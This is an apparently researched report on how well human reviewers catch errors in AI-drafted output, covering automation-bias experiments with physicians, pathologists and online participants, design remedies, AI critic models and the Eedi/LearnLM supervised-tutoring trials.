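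The physicians also finished with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 decisions in which CORA was right, a false alarm rate of about 10%. They corrected 31 of its errors. CORA alone would have scored 87.5%, about five points more than the physicians who had its help. CORA ran on Llama-4 Scout, an openly available model that was already well behind the best. With GPT-5, it answered 93% of a larger set of questions correctly, which would have left the physicians even fewer errors to correct.

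Whether physicians resisted a wrong answer depended heavily on its citations. They kept their own right answer in 8 of 23 cases when they thought at least one source supported CORA's wrong answer, compared with 23 of 25 when they thought none did. The numbers are small, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance. A catch rate measured on answers without citations could greatly overestimate how often reviewers catch errors when an assistant cites sources.

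*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and were free to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group received the recommendations unaltered, while for the other group the researchers had inserted deliberate errors in three of the six. The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points.

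This result shows that wrong recommendations can lower the scores of doctors trained to judge them. It doesn't show how many errors the doctors caught. Both groups had ChatGPT, so part of the gap may be the benefit of good advice that the second group did not get. Without an unaided group, that benefit can't be separated from the harm of wrong advice.

The doctors' first-choice diagnoses were right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. If the second group did as well as the first on the three cases without errors, it was right in about 62% of the three with errors, or 54% using the trial's adjusted difference. These rough estimates probably overstate how often doctors caught the errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so some of the right diagnoses may have come from doctors who never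 saw the wrong recommendation.

A later trial, in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, used the newer ChatGPT-5.1 and again made three of six recommendations wrong. Among its 72 physicians, all trained in AI, those who received cues about the recommendations' reliability scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw the recommendations alone. The physicians without cues had evidently made some mistakes that a prompt to look harder could have prevented.

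Older work on medical images produced even lower figures. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating 19.8% of the time and very experienced ones 45.5%. When it was correct, both groups were right about 80% of the time. A mammogram rating is a single category, though, so the radiologists had less to go on than a reviewer of text, who can notice a step in the reasoning that does not follow.

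*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated study of 223 health professionals, which also found that wrong AI advice made people less accurate than they were when working alone. Correct advice raised the chance of an accurate decision tenfold, so telling reviewers to ignore the assistant would be a poor solution.

Checking can work much better when the reviewer has an independent source of knowledge. According to *For the record*, a review of software that writes up medical consultations, human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A clinician who checks the note of her own consultation remembers what the patient said, and a misheard drug name may look odd on the page. Omissions are harder for her to spot because no wrong word draws her attention. Editing also takes time, an average of 4.5 minutes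 per draft note in simulations, which is far longer than a tutor in a live chat can spend on a message.

### What paid online participants do

Experiments with doctors are small because doctors' time is expensive. Researchers who recruit through online platforms can afford far larger samples, but the participants usually have no training in the task and little reason beyond their pay to care about the outcome.

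Beck and colleagues recruited 2,784 people through Prolific, a platform for paid studies. Each person checked ten suggested figures for carbon dioxide emissions against tables in company reports. Participants believed the suggestions came from an AI system, but the researchers had prepared them to control the errors. People accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to supply the correct figure for any error they flagged, even though that figure was in the table in front of them. Sceptics of AI detected errors more reliably than enthusiasts did, and a bonus for good performance made no consistent difference.

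A catch rate from a published experiment may not apply to other settings. Two operators could use the same assistant and the same written instructions and still catch different shares of its errors, because reviewers must enter a correction on one operator's review screen but only have to click on the other's.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) controlled the error rate more directly. Its 577 participants, also from Prolific, watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and saw it fail on one, three or five of them. They could then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and win 50 cents if it produced the right diagram. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Whether the tool had failed on easy or hard diagrams made no significant difference.

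This experiment measured how much people were willing to rely on the tool, not whether they could find its errors, because the screen told them which diagrams had failed. The bids also fell by less than one might expect. Someone who assumed that the tool would succeed as often for her as it had in the demonstration would bid up to 45 cents after one error and up to 25 cents after five. (Success also depended on her own instructions to the tool, which may explain some of the caution after a single error.) A reviewer is worse off because nothing tells her which drafts were wrong. If she misses most of the errors, the assistant's record will look better to her than it is, and she will have no reason to become more careful.

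People recruited online may also work less well with an assistant than people who do the work for a living. In the AutoAnalysis data, these crowdworkers tended to gain less from AI than other participants did. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this comparison is exploratory, since studies with crowdworkers also differ from other studies in their tasks and designs.

### From experiments to tutoring and advice

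Bengio and colleagues conclude that evidence of automation bias in work assisted by generative AI has accumulated since January 2025. They add that the size and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. Researchers have little access to data from real conversations, so they cannot easily check whether people behave the same way at work as in experiments.

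The finding that trained people often accept wrong output probably applies to tutors and advisers too. It appears among dermatologists, general physicians and radiologists, in several kinds of task, and some of them had far more time and expertise than a typical reviewer of chat messages. The percentages carry over much less well, because some differences between the settings would raise them and others would lower them.

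Errors were common in the experiments, making up half of the recommendations in the Pakistani trial, 30% of the mammogram suggestions after the first ten, and 12.5% of CORA's answers. In the Eedi trial, only about one draft in 700 had a factual error. A tutor might work for days without seeing one, and her attention would probably suffer, though none of the experiments tested error rates that low. The doctors in Pakistan also had an average of 12.5 minutes per case.

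On the other hand, a school maths problem is much easier than a diagnosis, and a tutor who works it out herself can see when a draft has the wrong answer. CORA and the physician were both wrong in 44 decisions, but a tutor and an assistant would rarely both be wrong about a problem for 13-year-olds. Neither set of experiments closely resembles checking whether a draft misquotes the pupil. The carbon dioxide task comes nearest, because participants had to compare a suggestion with a source on the same screen.

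An adviser at a debt charity falls between the two groups of participants. She has more training and more concern for the client than someone paid to read emissions tables, but she may not be a qualified lawyer. The results for doctors might therefore overstate how many legal errors she would catch, although she could make up some of the difference by dealing with the same narrow set of debt questions repeatedly.

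The form of the task is another obstacle. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised evidence on AI support for diagnosis comes from fixed written cases and structured tasks, where the facts do not change while the doctor is reading. In a conversation like the debt client's, the stakes rise partway through, so the adviser might have to go back to a message she had good reason to approve when she first read it.

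## Why do reviewers miss errors, and what helps them?

An adviser may know how long a debtor has to answer a court claim and still approve an AI assistant's draft that gives the wrong deadline. She may trust the assistant too readily, build on its draft instead of thinking the case through, or lack the time to check the court form. These causes call for different remedies. Researchers have tested several, and some had no effect or made reviewers worse at catching errors.

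### Accepting the assistant's answer

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) explains that automation bias produces errors of commission and errors of omission. In an error of commission, a person adopts a wrong output without examining it critically, as when a tutor approves a draft that misquotes the pupil. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, the debt charity's escalation rule might fail to pick up the client's remark that his family would be better off without him, and an adviser who sees no alert might assume that all is well.

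Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, attribute automation bias to the effort of checking. People form a general impression of how good an AI system is and follow it instead of examining each suggestion. Adding an explanation can make this worse, because people may take its mere presence as a sign that the system is competent. As a remedy, they tested "cognitive forcing", which means designing the screen so that people have to stop and think before they accept a suggestion.

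The study's 199 participants, recruited online, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from pictures of meals. A simulated AI system named the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the questions. One group worked without the AI. A second group saw its suggestion immediately, with an explanation and in some cases how confident it was. A third group, the forcing group, had to choose an answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to get it.

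| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing more than tripled the share of right answers, but people with no AI still did far better on those questions. Forcing also did not improve overall accuracy. Judging from the averages, it lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right, which cancelled out most of the gain. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so these results are not evidence that deciding first works better than a simple delay.

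Deciding before seeing the assistant's answer takes as long as solving the problem. A tutor can find the highest common factor of 6 and 9 in a few seconds, but an adviser might have to draft most of a letter, which is the work the assistant was supposed to save her. Deciding first also leaves many errors in place. The dermatologists who used CORA all answered before they saw its advice, and they still gave up more than a third of their right answers when that advice was wrong. There was no comparison group that saw the advice straight away, so it is unclear whether answering first helped them.

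Reviewers may not welcome such a design either. The more participants in Buçinca and colleagues' study liked and trusted the system, the worse they did when its suggestions were wrong. An operator that lets its reviewers vote for their favourite design could therefore end up with the one that leads them to miss the most errors.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested cognitive forcing questions with output from a real language model. In the summer of 2025, 214 people reviewed plans and drafts that GPT-4o had produced for five writing tasks, such as tidying up council meeting minutes. Three of the five plans contained a planted error, which carried over into the draft. Before giving feedback, some participants answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some considered what would happen if a key step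 changed, some did both, and some did neither.

None of the question sets significantly reduced acceptance of the faulty drafts compared with no questions. Ghosh and colleagues nevertheless recommend the questions about assumptions, which did significantly better than the what-if questions in a direct comparison. That recommendation looks shaky. After they adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the odds of giving accurate feedback were less than half as high for people who answered the assumption questions as for people who had no questions. The researchers assigned participants to the versions in rotation, but only 45 people completed the version with assumption questions, compared with 60 for the version without questions. Those who stayed may have been unusually patient. The questions did not make the work feel significantly more demanding, but this evidence gives little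 reason to add them to a review screen.

### Starting from a draft

Even a reviewer who does not simply accept a suggestion may stay too close to it. Psychologists call this anchoring. The first figure or phrase a person sees pulls her judgment towards it.

Rosbach and colleagues measured the pull among 28 people who work in pathology, nearly all of them pathologists. Each estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. After at least two weeks, they estimated the same images again with a working AI system's figure on the screen. About half of the system's figures were highly accurate, and the rest contained substantial errors. A statistical model of the second round gave roughly this result:

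final estimate = constant + 0.55 × own earlier estimate + 0.44 × AI's estimate

If the AI's figure was ten points higher, the expert's final figure tended to be more than four points higher. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because averaging two independent estimates often reduces error. Without a time limit, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points.

The picture was less favourable at the 25% mark, the minimum share of tumour cells needed for a common kind of DNA sequencing. The experts moved to the AI's side of that line in 67 of 560 judgments, and they were wrong to do so in 38 of them. So the AI improved the average estimate while slightly increasing the number of wrong calls where it mattered for the patient. (Those 38 cases make up 7% of all the judgments, including those where the AI was right, so the figure says little about what share of its errors the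 experts caught.)

Anchoring on a text is more likely to affect what an adviser looks for than to draw her towards a compromise. If she thinks the client has 14 days and the draft gives him 28, settling on 21 would not help him. But she corrects the sentences in front of her and may not notice that one is missing, such as a warning that the client can ask for more time. To guard against this, before opening the draft she could note the two or three facts that the answer must contain. That would take much less time than writing a full answer, but Rosbach and colleagues did not test this or any other remedy.

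### Looking for confirmation

Reviewers might catch more errors if they had more time to research an answer. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 106 freelancers about 20 minutes of web research for each of 48 two-choice questions on law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. The freelancers first saw GPT-4's answer, and knew that such answers were correct "most of the time, but not all of the time". The actual rate was 75%.

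Their research left the freelancers more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suspect confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that fits what we already believe. A freelancer who found support for one claim in an answer may have become more confident in the whole answer. Similarly, an adviser who confirms that the draft names the right form and court might then feel more confident about a deadline she has not looked up.

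Half of the freelancers also received a list of questions to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them test its own answer. The list did not help: freelancers who had it were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without it. In the first wave of the experiment, the group with the list did slightly but statistically significantly worse. That difference disappeared in a second wave, when the researchers paid a bonus for each right answer and relaxed the rules on time. Experts who looked at the lists thought only about 40% of the questions would lead a layperson in a useful direction.

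Another ten people did the research without any answer from GPT-4 and also averaged 73%. People who spent twenty minutes checking GPT-4's answers therefore did no better than if they had worked from scratch or accepted every answer unchecked. Even conscientious reviewers may add very little when checking claims in a field they don't know.

Hearing the opposite case may be more useful. In an earlier experiment by the same team, 192 people discussed four questions each with GPT-3.5, taking about seven minutes per question. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. Their overall accuracy was not significantly better, but they did better when the model's own answer was wrong. The researchers had not set out to test this, and the model is several generations old. Still, reading the arguments takes only a minute or so. An adviser could ask the assistant to argue that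 the deadline in its draft is wrong, and see whether the argument points to something she can look up.

### When errors are rare

A tutor who sees one factual error in 700 drafts has little reason to expect one in the next draft. One remedy is to mix in drafts with planted errors, so that she sees errors more often and finds out immediately when she misses one. Airport security services do this by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of bags.

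*EduPanel* (2026) used planted errors to test how well people review language-model output. The researchers altered some of the ratings that a panel of AI models had given to videos of lessons, then had experts in teaching review the ratings. The experts detected 29% of the altered ratings that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four. The experiment did not test whether finding planted errors made the experts more alert to later ones.

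If a tutoring service added one draft with a planted error for every 50 real drafts, tutors would have 2% more to read. The choice of errors matters more than the extra reading. If the operator plants only wrong sums, tutors may get better at spotting those but not at noticing when a draft misquotes the pupil, a recurring mistake in the Eedi trial.

Shorter shifts might also help if attention fades, but the experiments don't show how short they should be, since Buçinca and colleagues' task took an average of 15 minutes and Ghosh and colleagues' took about an hour. To look for the point at which its own tutors tire, an operator could plant similar errors early and late in a shift and compare how many the tutors find.

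### Fluent and confident wording

Readers tend to judge an assistant's answer by its surface features. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who evaluated language models' answers relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations. An assistant can give a wrong answer these features as easily as a right one.

The natural remedy, having the assistant say when it is unsure, has had mixed results in two trials. In Buçinca and colleagues' trial, participants who saw the AI's percentage confidence whenever it was uncertain did no better than those who saw only the explanation. The trial that gave physicians reliability cues with ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations had a better result. The trials differ in too many ways to show which feature explains this, but the later one at least involved trained people and a fairly recent assistant.

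Reviewers can read a warning in a few seconds, but how much warnings help depends on how well they match the errors. When a LearnLM draft misquoted a pupil's answer, a warning would have helped only if the model had been somewhat uncertain about what it was copying. Tutors will probably stop reading warnings if most of them appear on correct drafts.

### When checking takes too much effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they stand to gain from it, so they doubt that automation bias is an unavoidable flaw in human thinking. On this view, an explanation reduces overreliance only if using it is much easier than doing the task oneself.

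In an experiment with mazes, a simulated AI system suggested an exit to participants and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the suggested path highlighted, and whenever the suggestion was wrong, that path went through a wall. The highlighting made no difference in small and medium-sized mazes. In the largest, 50-by-50 mazes, it reduced the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted, because following a highlighted path is far quicker than solving a maze of that size. Written directions ("left, up, right") did not help in the medium-sized mazes, because people had to trace them square by square.

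A link to the exact passage in a source should work like the highlighted path. An adviser who clicks through to the line of the court form that gives the deadline can check it against the assistant's answer in seconds. A link to the front page of a 40-page guide is more like the written directions, because the adviser still has to find the right passage.

An assistant can cite a genuine passage that does not support its answer, and a reviewer who never opens the link sees only that there is a source. The mazes did not have this weakness, because a wrong path always crossed a wall that anyone following it could see. CORA's citations misled physicians in this way, and they tended to give up a right answer when they believed that a source backed CORA's wrong one. Links to sources are therefore useful if reviewers open them, but could do more harm than good if reviewers only check that they are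 there.

An experiment on AI reviewers suggests how much catching errors depends on checking the source. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5, a current model, checked short financial briefs drafted by AI and could look up a limited number of lines in the companies' published accounts. With no lookups it caught none of the planted errors. With one it caught 32%, with three 48%, and with nine all of them. The experiment did not test people, who might find some figures suspicious without looking anything up, but a plausible wrong number gives a human reviewer as little to go on as it gave the model. The first lookup helped most, because the model was about twice as good as chance at choosing which line to check. An adviser with time to check only one thing would do well to check the deadline.

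If people do weigh effort against gain, paying them for accuracy should help too, but the evidence conflicts. Larger payments for right answers reduced overreliance in the maze tasks, while a bonus made no consistent difference when Beck and colleagues' participants checked emissions figures. Recchia and colleagues found that telling people about a £6 bonus had no effect, but that bonus depended on whether an AI model could successfully imitate their questioning, so it was a weak incentive to get the answer right.

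### A second AI as critic

An operator can also have another AI model check each draft and flag possible errors for the reviewer. This takes none of the reviewer's time until the model flags something.

How much a critic catches varies widely. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025) tested whether a model could find errors deliberately added to a table of information from published studies. The model caught one of ten wrong publication dates and one of four stray pieces of text. It missed all 40 cells made wrong by swapping rows or columns, and cited page numbers to support them. Claude Sonnet 5.5's perfect score with nine lookups suggests that newer models can do much better, at least on a narrow task where each figure has one right value that the model can look up.

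False alarms are a bigger problem when errors are rare. Suppose a critic had checked the 3,617 drafts in the Eedi trial and wrongly flagged 5% of the correct ones. The tutors would have received about 180 false alarms. Even if the critic had caught all five factual errors, 97% of its flags would have been wrong, and tutors might well have learned to dismiss them. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes one way to reduce false alarms. GPT-5 looks for mistakes in published research papers, and then a second round of GPT-5 checks each supposed mistake and discards those it classifies as false alarms. This second round could also discard real errors, and because the same model does both jobs, a misunderstanding in the first round may well recur in the second.

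The same concern applies when the critic resembles the assistant that wrote the draft. Suppose the tutor who catches 12 of 20 wrong drafts is given a critic that catches half of the 20. If the critic's misses are independent of hers, it will flag four of the eight she overlooks, and together they will catch 16. If it notices only errors she would have caught anyway, the total will stay at 12. The total could even fall below 12 if she reads less carefully because the critic has raised no objection, which would be an error of omission.

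A critic may also adopt another system's mistake because it relies on that system's output. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked language models to look for security flaws in code and gave them notes from an automated analysis tool. When the researchers inserted a false note saying that a missing safety check was present, the models detected fewer real flaws, by up to 19 percentage points. False notes that a check was missing did much less harm, because the models tended to look for the check in those cases but accepted notes that it was present.

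Telling the models to be sceptical did not reliably help. One instruction that had worked well in development failed when Liu and Gao tried it on new code. Having the model verify each note separately, then showing it which ones had turned out to be false, was more effective. This raised one model's accuracy by 12 points, but another model's gain was about half as large and not statistically significant. The extra step uses more computing but no human time.

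These experiments concern code, but the precaution is easy to apply elsewhere. If the charity's assistant says in its draft that it has checked the deadline against the court form, the operator should delete that sentence before sending the critic the draft and the form.

### Training, workload and freedom to disagree

Training reviewers to be critical of AI is often recommended, but the evidence for it is limited. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had all taken a course that covered this, and wrong recommendations still lowered their scores. The trial had no untrained group, so they might have done even worse without the course. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical studies in which prompts at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than lessons about biases did. Experience in the subject may protect reviewers more than such training does. In Rosbach and colleagues' study, experts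 who had worked in pathology longer relied less on the AI.

Time pressure, by contrast, made the experts rely more on the AI. Rosbach and colleagues gave them a ten-second countdown for half of the images. With the countdown, the weight of the AI's estimate in the experts' final figures rose from 0.41 to 0.48, while the weight of their own earlier estimates fell from 0.57 to 0.50. The AI's estimate led experts to abandon a correct call equally often with and without the countdown, 19 times in 280 judgments, but their final figures in those cases were off by an average of 28 points with it and 19 without. These are small numbers, and a countdown is not quite the same as a queue. But ten seconds is roughly what a tutor with eight chats would have for each draft, and she is likely to have much less experience than a pathologist. Giving her fewer chats costs the operator money, but it also makes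 other remedies possible, since in ten seconds she cannot open a source or work out her own answer to anything but the simplest problem.

Reviewers also need to be able to disagree without facing extra work or other penalties. In Beck and colleagues' study, for example, participants had to supply the correct figure for each error they flagged. An operator could add a button that sends a doubtful draft to a colleague, so that a reviewer who senses a problem doesn't have to solve it immediately. Somebody still has to correct the draft, and the user has to wait for it.

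The other drawbacks of correcting an AI depend on the employer. The experiments are a poor guide to these because their participants could reject the AI's suggestion without annoying anyone. Paying reviewers per completed chat discourages corrections, and a charity may stop asking a volunteer to review answers if she keeps sending them back.

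## What happens when human tutors supervise an AI tutor?

The tutors in the Google and Eedi trial were better placed to catch mistakes than most reviewers in the experiments. All 17 were qualified teachers checking school maths, and they worked with real pupils during ordinary lessons. The trial shows fairly clearly how pupils fared with a supervised AI tutor, but much less clearly what the supervision added.

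### How the first Eedi trial worked

The trial ran for seven weeks in May and June 2025 with 165 pupils. On Eedi's platform, pupils work through short units of multiple-choice questions, and each wrong option matches a known misconception. When a pupil got the first question of a unit wrong, the platform offered help and then showed the same question again.

The researchers randomly assigned each pupil to either written hints (91 pupils) or live chat (74 pupils). Each time a pupil in the live chat group entered a chat, the platform randomly assigned them either a tutor writing alone or a tutor supervising LearnLM. Because the same pupil could get both, differences in ability between pupils are unlikely to explain differences between the two kinds of chat.

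In supervised chats, tutors were told to revise each of LearnLM's drafts until they were satisfied sending it as their own. They approved 2,691 of the 3,617 drafts (74.4%) unchanged and edited the other 926. The median edit was 59 characters.

Some tutors only deleted an emoji. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports that the approval rate rises to 76.4% if changes of one or two characters count as approvals. An Eedi press release gives 82.3% for what appears to be the same measure.

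After the trial, the researchers sorted the 926 changes by main purpose, with help from an AI model and two of the tutors. The largest group, 44.3%, changed the pacing. Typically, the pupil had found the right answer and LearnLM suggested asking why it was right, but the tutor let the pupil return to the lesson instead. A further 19.5% adjusted the tone or persona.

A further 33.6% improved "factual or contextual clarity". In one chat about a graph, the tutor replaced LearnLM's question about what subtracting 0 from 20 meant in this context with one about how many students were in the class. A confused pupil could probably answer the tutor's question more easily, though LearnLM's was not wrong.

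### What the pupils learned

The table gives the estimated success rate after each kind of help, with 95% credible intervals in brackets. If the researchers' statistical model is right, each interval has a 95% chance of containing the true rate.

| | Written hint | Tutor alone | Tutor supervising LearnLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got the same question right on the second try | 65.4% (63.8 to 66.9) | 91.2% (88.5 to 93.6) | 93.0% (90.4 to 95.3) |
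| Got at least one question in the unit right after the help | 86.8% (85.7 to 88.0) | 94.9% (92.6 to 96.8) | 95.4% (93.1 to 97.1) |
| Got the first question of the next unit right | 56.2% (54.2 to 58.2) | 60.7% (55.8 to 65.4) | 66.2% (61.1 to 71.2) |

Both kinds of chat were clearly better than written hints at helping pupils correct a mistake, and they differed little from each other. The result that attracted attention is in the last row: when pupils moved on to a new topic, supervised LearnLM did 5.5 percentage points better than tutors alone, with an interval from −1.4 to +12.4. The researchers estimated a 93.6% probability that supervised LearnLM was better. An advantage is therefore likely, but it could be tiny or very large.

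The press release went further and said the AI doubled the human tutor's impact on this measure. It compared the AI's gain of about 10 points over written hints with the human tutor's gain of about 4.5. The interval for the human tutor's gain runs from −0.7 to +9.7, so the ratio means very little.

The comparison also calls for caution because its 704 chats involved at most 74 pupils, so it has fewer than 704 independent observations. It includes only chats after which the pupil started the next unit on the same day, which happened after 70% of supervised chats and 75% of chats with a tutor alone. This difference may be due to chance, but if supervised chats left slower pupils too little time to start the next unit, the pupils who did start it would have been a slightly stronger group.

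Supervised chats took longer, according to Bibi Groot, Eedi's chief impact officer, in Black Enterprise's *AI Tutors, With A Little Human Help, Offer ‘Reliable’ Instruction, Study Finds* (2026). The extra time on the problem may by itself explain why pupils learned more. In Eedi's *AI in Education #7*, Groot offers another explanation, that LearnLM asked pupils to reason through their mistake, while experienced teachers tended to diagnose and fix it quickly. Both explanations could be true, since getting a pupil to reason takes time.

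### What did the supervisors add?

No group of pupils used LearnLM without a supervisor. The trial can therefore show what happened when an AI tutor worked with a human one, but not what effect the human's checks had. *Research Notes*, from Stanford's SCALE Initiative, nevertheless took the results to suggest that AI can be a reliable teaching tool "on its own". Tutors changed a quarter of the drafts, and nobody knows how pupils would have done with the originals.

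Tutors said that pupils became frustrated when LearnLM kept asking questions, and some lost interest completely. Without supervision, pupils would presumably have done worse, because even a good question doesn't help a pupil who has given up.

However, the tutors' most frequent change was to cut LearnLM's questions short. If Groot is right that those questions produced the advantage on new topics, the tutors' supervision might have kept pupils happier while slightly reducing what they learned. Tutors also told interviewers that they had picked up ideas from LearnLM's drafts. If they used those ideas when writing alone, the trial would understate the difference between the two kinds of chat.

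Two other studies compared AI tutors with human ones, and their results differ somewhat. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutoring, human tutoring by video call and no tutoring for the GRE, an American admissions test for postgraduate study. The AI tutors worked live with students and produced learning gains equivalent to the human tutors'. People preparing for graduate school are older and presumably more motivated than most 14-year-olds, so they may need less help persisting with a difficult problem.

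The other study, reported in News Anyway's *AI maths tutor keeps sixth formers working harder* (2026), looked at students' experience of tutoring. Cambridge researchers gave 149 students aged 16 to 18 very hard maths problems, with help from a human tutor, the AI tutor Khanmigo Lite or a web search. Afterwards, 5.8% of the human-tutored students felt stressed, compared with 19.2% of those with the AI and 32% of those searching the web. The AI group also reported working significantly harder than the human-tutored group.

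Megan Ennion, who led the Cambridge study, thinks a chatbot is worse than a teacher at noticing confusion, frustration and disengagement. The Eedi tutors' pacing edits fit that view. But the Cambridge study covered a single session at one college, and its human tutors taught the students themselves. A supervisor who only edits an AI's messages might relieve less stress than they did.

A more direct test would be to send LearnLM's drafts without review in some randomly chosen chats, while a tutor watched and could step in. Comparing those chats with fully reviewed ones would show what pupils gain from having a tutor approve every message. A school might reasonably hesitate to allow this test without some evidence that unreviewed messages were safe.

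### Errors among the approved drafts

The report on the trial and Eedi's press release both present the five factual errors as the result of an audit of all the drafts. But the more detailed description of the method covers only the 926 drafts that tutors changed. The researchers and tutors compared each of those with the message the tutor sent and flagged factual errors. They apparently never searched the 2,691 approved drafts for errors.

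All five known errors are therefore ones that a tutor had changed. Besides the wrong common factor and the misquoted answers, they include a stray Chinese word for "triangle" and a request for three numbers when there were only two. An error that a tutor overlooked would have reached the pupil and not been counted.

The rate of about one error in 700 drafts is thus a minimum, because it counts only the five errors that tutors caught, and the trial did not measure what share of all errors they caught. If they caught only a third, which is about how often the dermatologists reached the right answer when CORA was wrong, there would have been 15 errors, ten of which reached pupils, and the true rate would be about one in 240. That is still low, and a teacher writing quickly might do no better, but the audit did not cover the messages that tutors wrote themselves, so there is no human error rate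 for comparison.

This gap would take little work to close. The platform logged every draft, the tutor's decision and the final message, so maths teachers who had not worked on the trial could read the approved drafts alongside the pupils' answers. At 20 seconds each, reading all 2,691 would take about 15 hours.

The audit also found no harmful content. This result is more convincing than the error count, because a tutor would be more likely to notice a cruel or sexual message than a wrong digit. But the main analysis included only 467 supervised chats. Eedi's newsletter refers to more than 3,000 conversations, but that figure seems to count drafts. Even if none of the 467 chats contained anything harmful, the true rate could plausibly be as high as one chat in 150, which would matter a great deal on a platform with hundreds of thousands of pupils.

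### The cost of checking every message

In the role-play after the trial, tutors supervising LearnLM handled about 50% more chats at once than tutors working alone, but only 16% more chats an hour, because each chat took longer (5.1 minutes on average, compared with 3.9). This works out to 41.2 chats an hour with LearnLM and 35.4 without.

At a typical British online tutor's rate of £35.29 an hour, that reduces the cost of a chat from about £1.00 to 86p. Computing accounts for less than half a penny of the 86p, and the tutor's time for the rest. An operator that stopped reviewing messages could in principle provide the same chat for under a penny. Better drafts or a faster screen could never save as much, so operators will be tempted to remove the reviewer whether or not the evidence supports it.

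According to its newsletter, Eedi wants to reduce the checking by letting the AI run independently and alerting a human moderator when a conversation goes off track. This would replace review before delivery with escalation.

Some of the tutors' work might still get done after this change. Software can detect a message like "Can I go now?", and better instructions could stop LearnLM from questioning a pupil who already has the right answer. The prompt could also include earlier sessions, so the AI could greet a pupil it had helped before.

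The edits for factual or contextual clarity, about 311 or one for every 12 drafts, would be harder to replace. Like the wrong common factor, a slightly confusing question or a misquoted answer would not trigger an alert, so pupils would have to notice the problem themselves.

### Eedi's next two trials

A second trial with Google DeepMind began in spring 2026. Eedi's *Launched* describes 1,525 pupils at ten UK secondary schools, aged roughly 12 to 15, in four conditions:

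- practice questions and recorded videos, without a tutor
- an AI tutor that knows the question and the pupil's likely misconception
- the same AI tutor with additional information about the pupil, such as past performance
- a human tutor without AI

Human tutors review every message in both AI conditions and can edit or reject it. The study mainly tests whether knowing more about the pupil makes the AI a better tutor.

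The design corrects several weaknesses of the first trial. Each pupil stays in one condition throughout, so the effects can build up over time, and the main outcome is the score on STAR Maths, a standardised test that Eedi did not write. The comparison with human tutors will show what the AI adds to a tutor. But no group uses the AI without review, so this trial cannot isolate the supervisors' contribution either.

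It may also miss small effects. AEA RCT Registry's *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026) sets out a plan for 1,200 pupils, with which the researchers expected a 58.6% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between the two AI conditions. They would be less likely to detect an equally small difference between either AI condition and human tutoring, because the plan assigned 375 pupils to each AI condition and only 225 to human tutors. The additional pupils should help somewhat.

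Eedi first promised results for summer 2026 and then for September, but none appear to be public yet.

*Bridging the Gap* (Goel, 2026) registers a third trial, for the 2026–27 school year, with about 15,000 pupils in 28 UK schools. An AI dialogue opens when a pupil answers incorrectly, and a live human tutor joins if the pupil asks for help. The registered plan moves away from message-by-message review and includes no step for approving messages before pupils receive them.

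This arrangement works for pupils who know they are stuck, but it does little for those who have accepted a wrong explanation, because they have no reason to call anyone. The trial compares classes with and without the platform, so it can show how an AI tutor performs with the lighter oversight that most schools could afford, but not whether pupils would have learned more with closer supervision.

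### When the AI advises the tutor

An operator can also reverse the roles, so that the tutor writes the messages and the AI helps her only when she asks. In *Tutor CoPilot*, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) tested this arrangement in a school district in the southern United States. Tutors taught maths by chat to pupils in grades 3 to 6, most of them from low-income families. When a tutor pressed a button, Tutor CoPilot offered three replies to a pupil's mistake. She could edit them, ask for new ones, choose a different teaching strategy or ignore them.

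The trial included 783 tutors and 1,013 pupils, and the researchers randomly assigned 388 of the tutors to have access to the tool. These tutors' pupils were 4 percentage points more likely to pass the short test at the end of a lesson. Among pupils of lower-rated tutors, the gain was 9 points. Tutors with access also asked more probing questions and gave less generic praise. Wang and colleagues estimate the cost at $20 per tutor per year.

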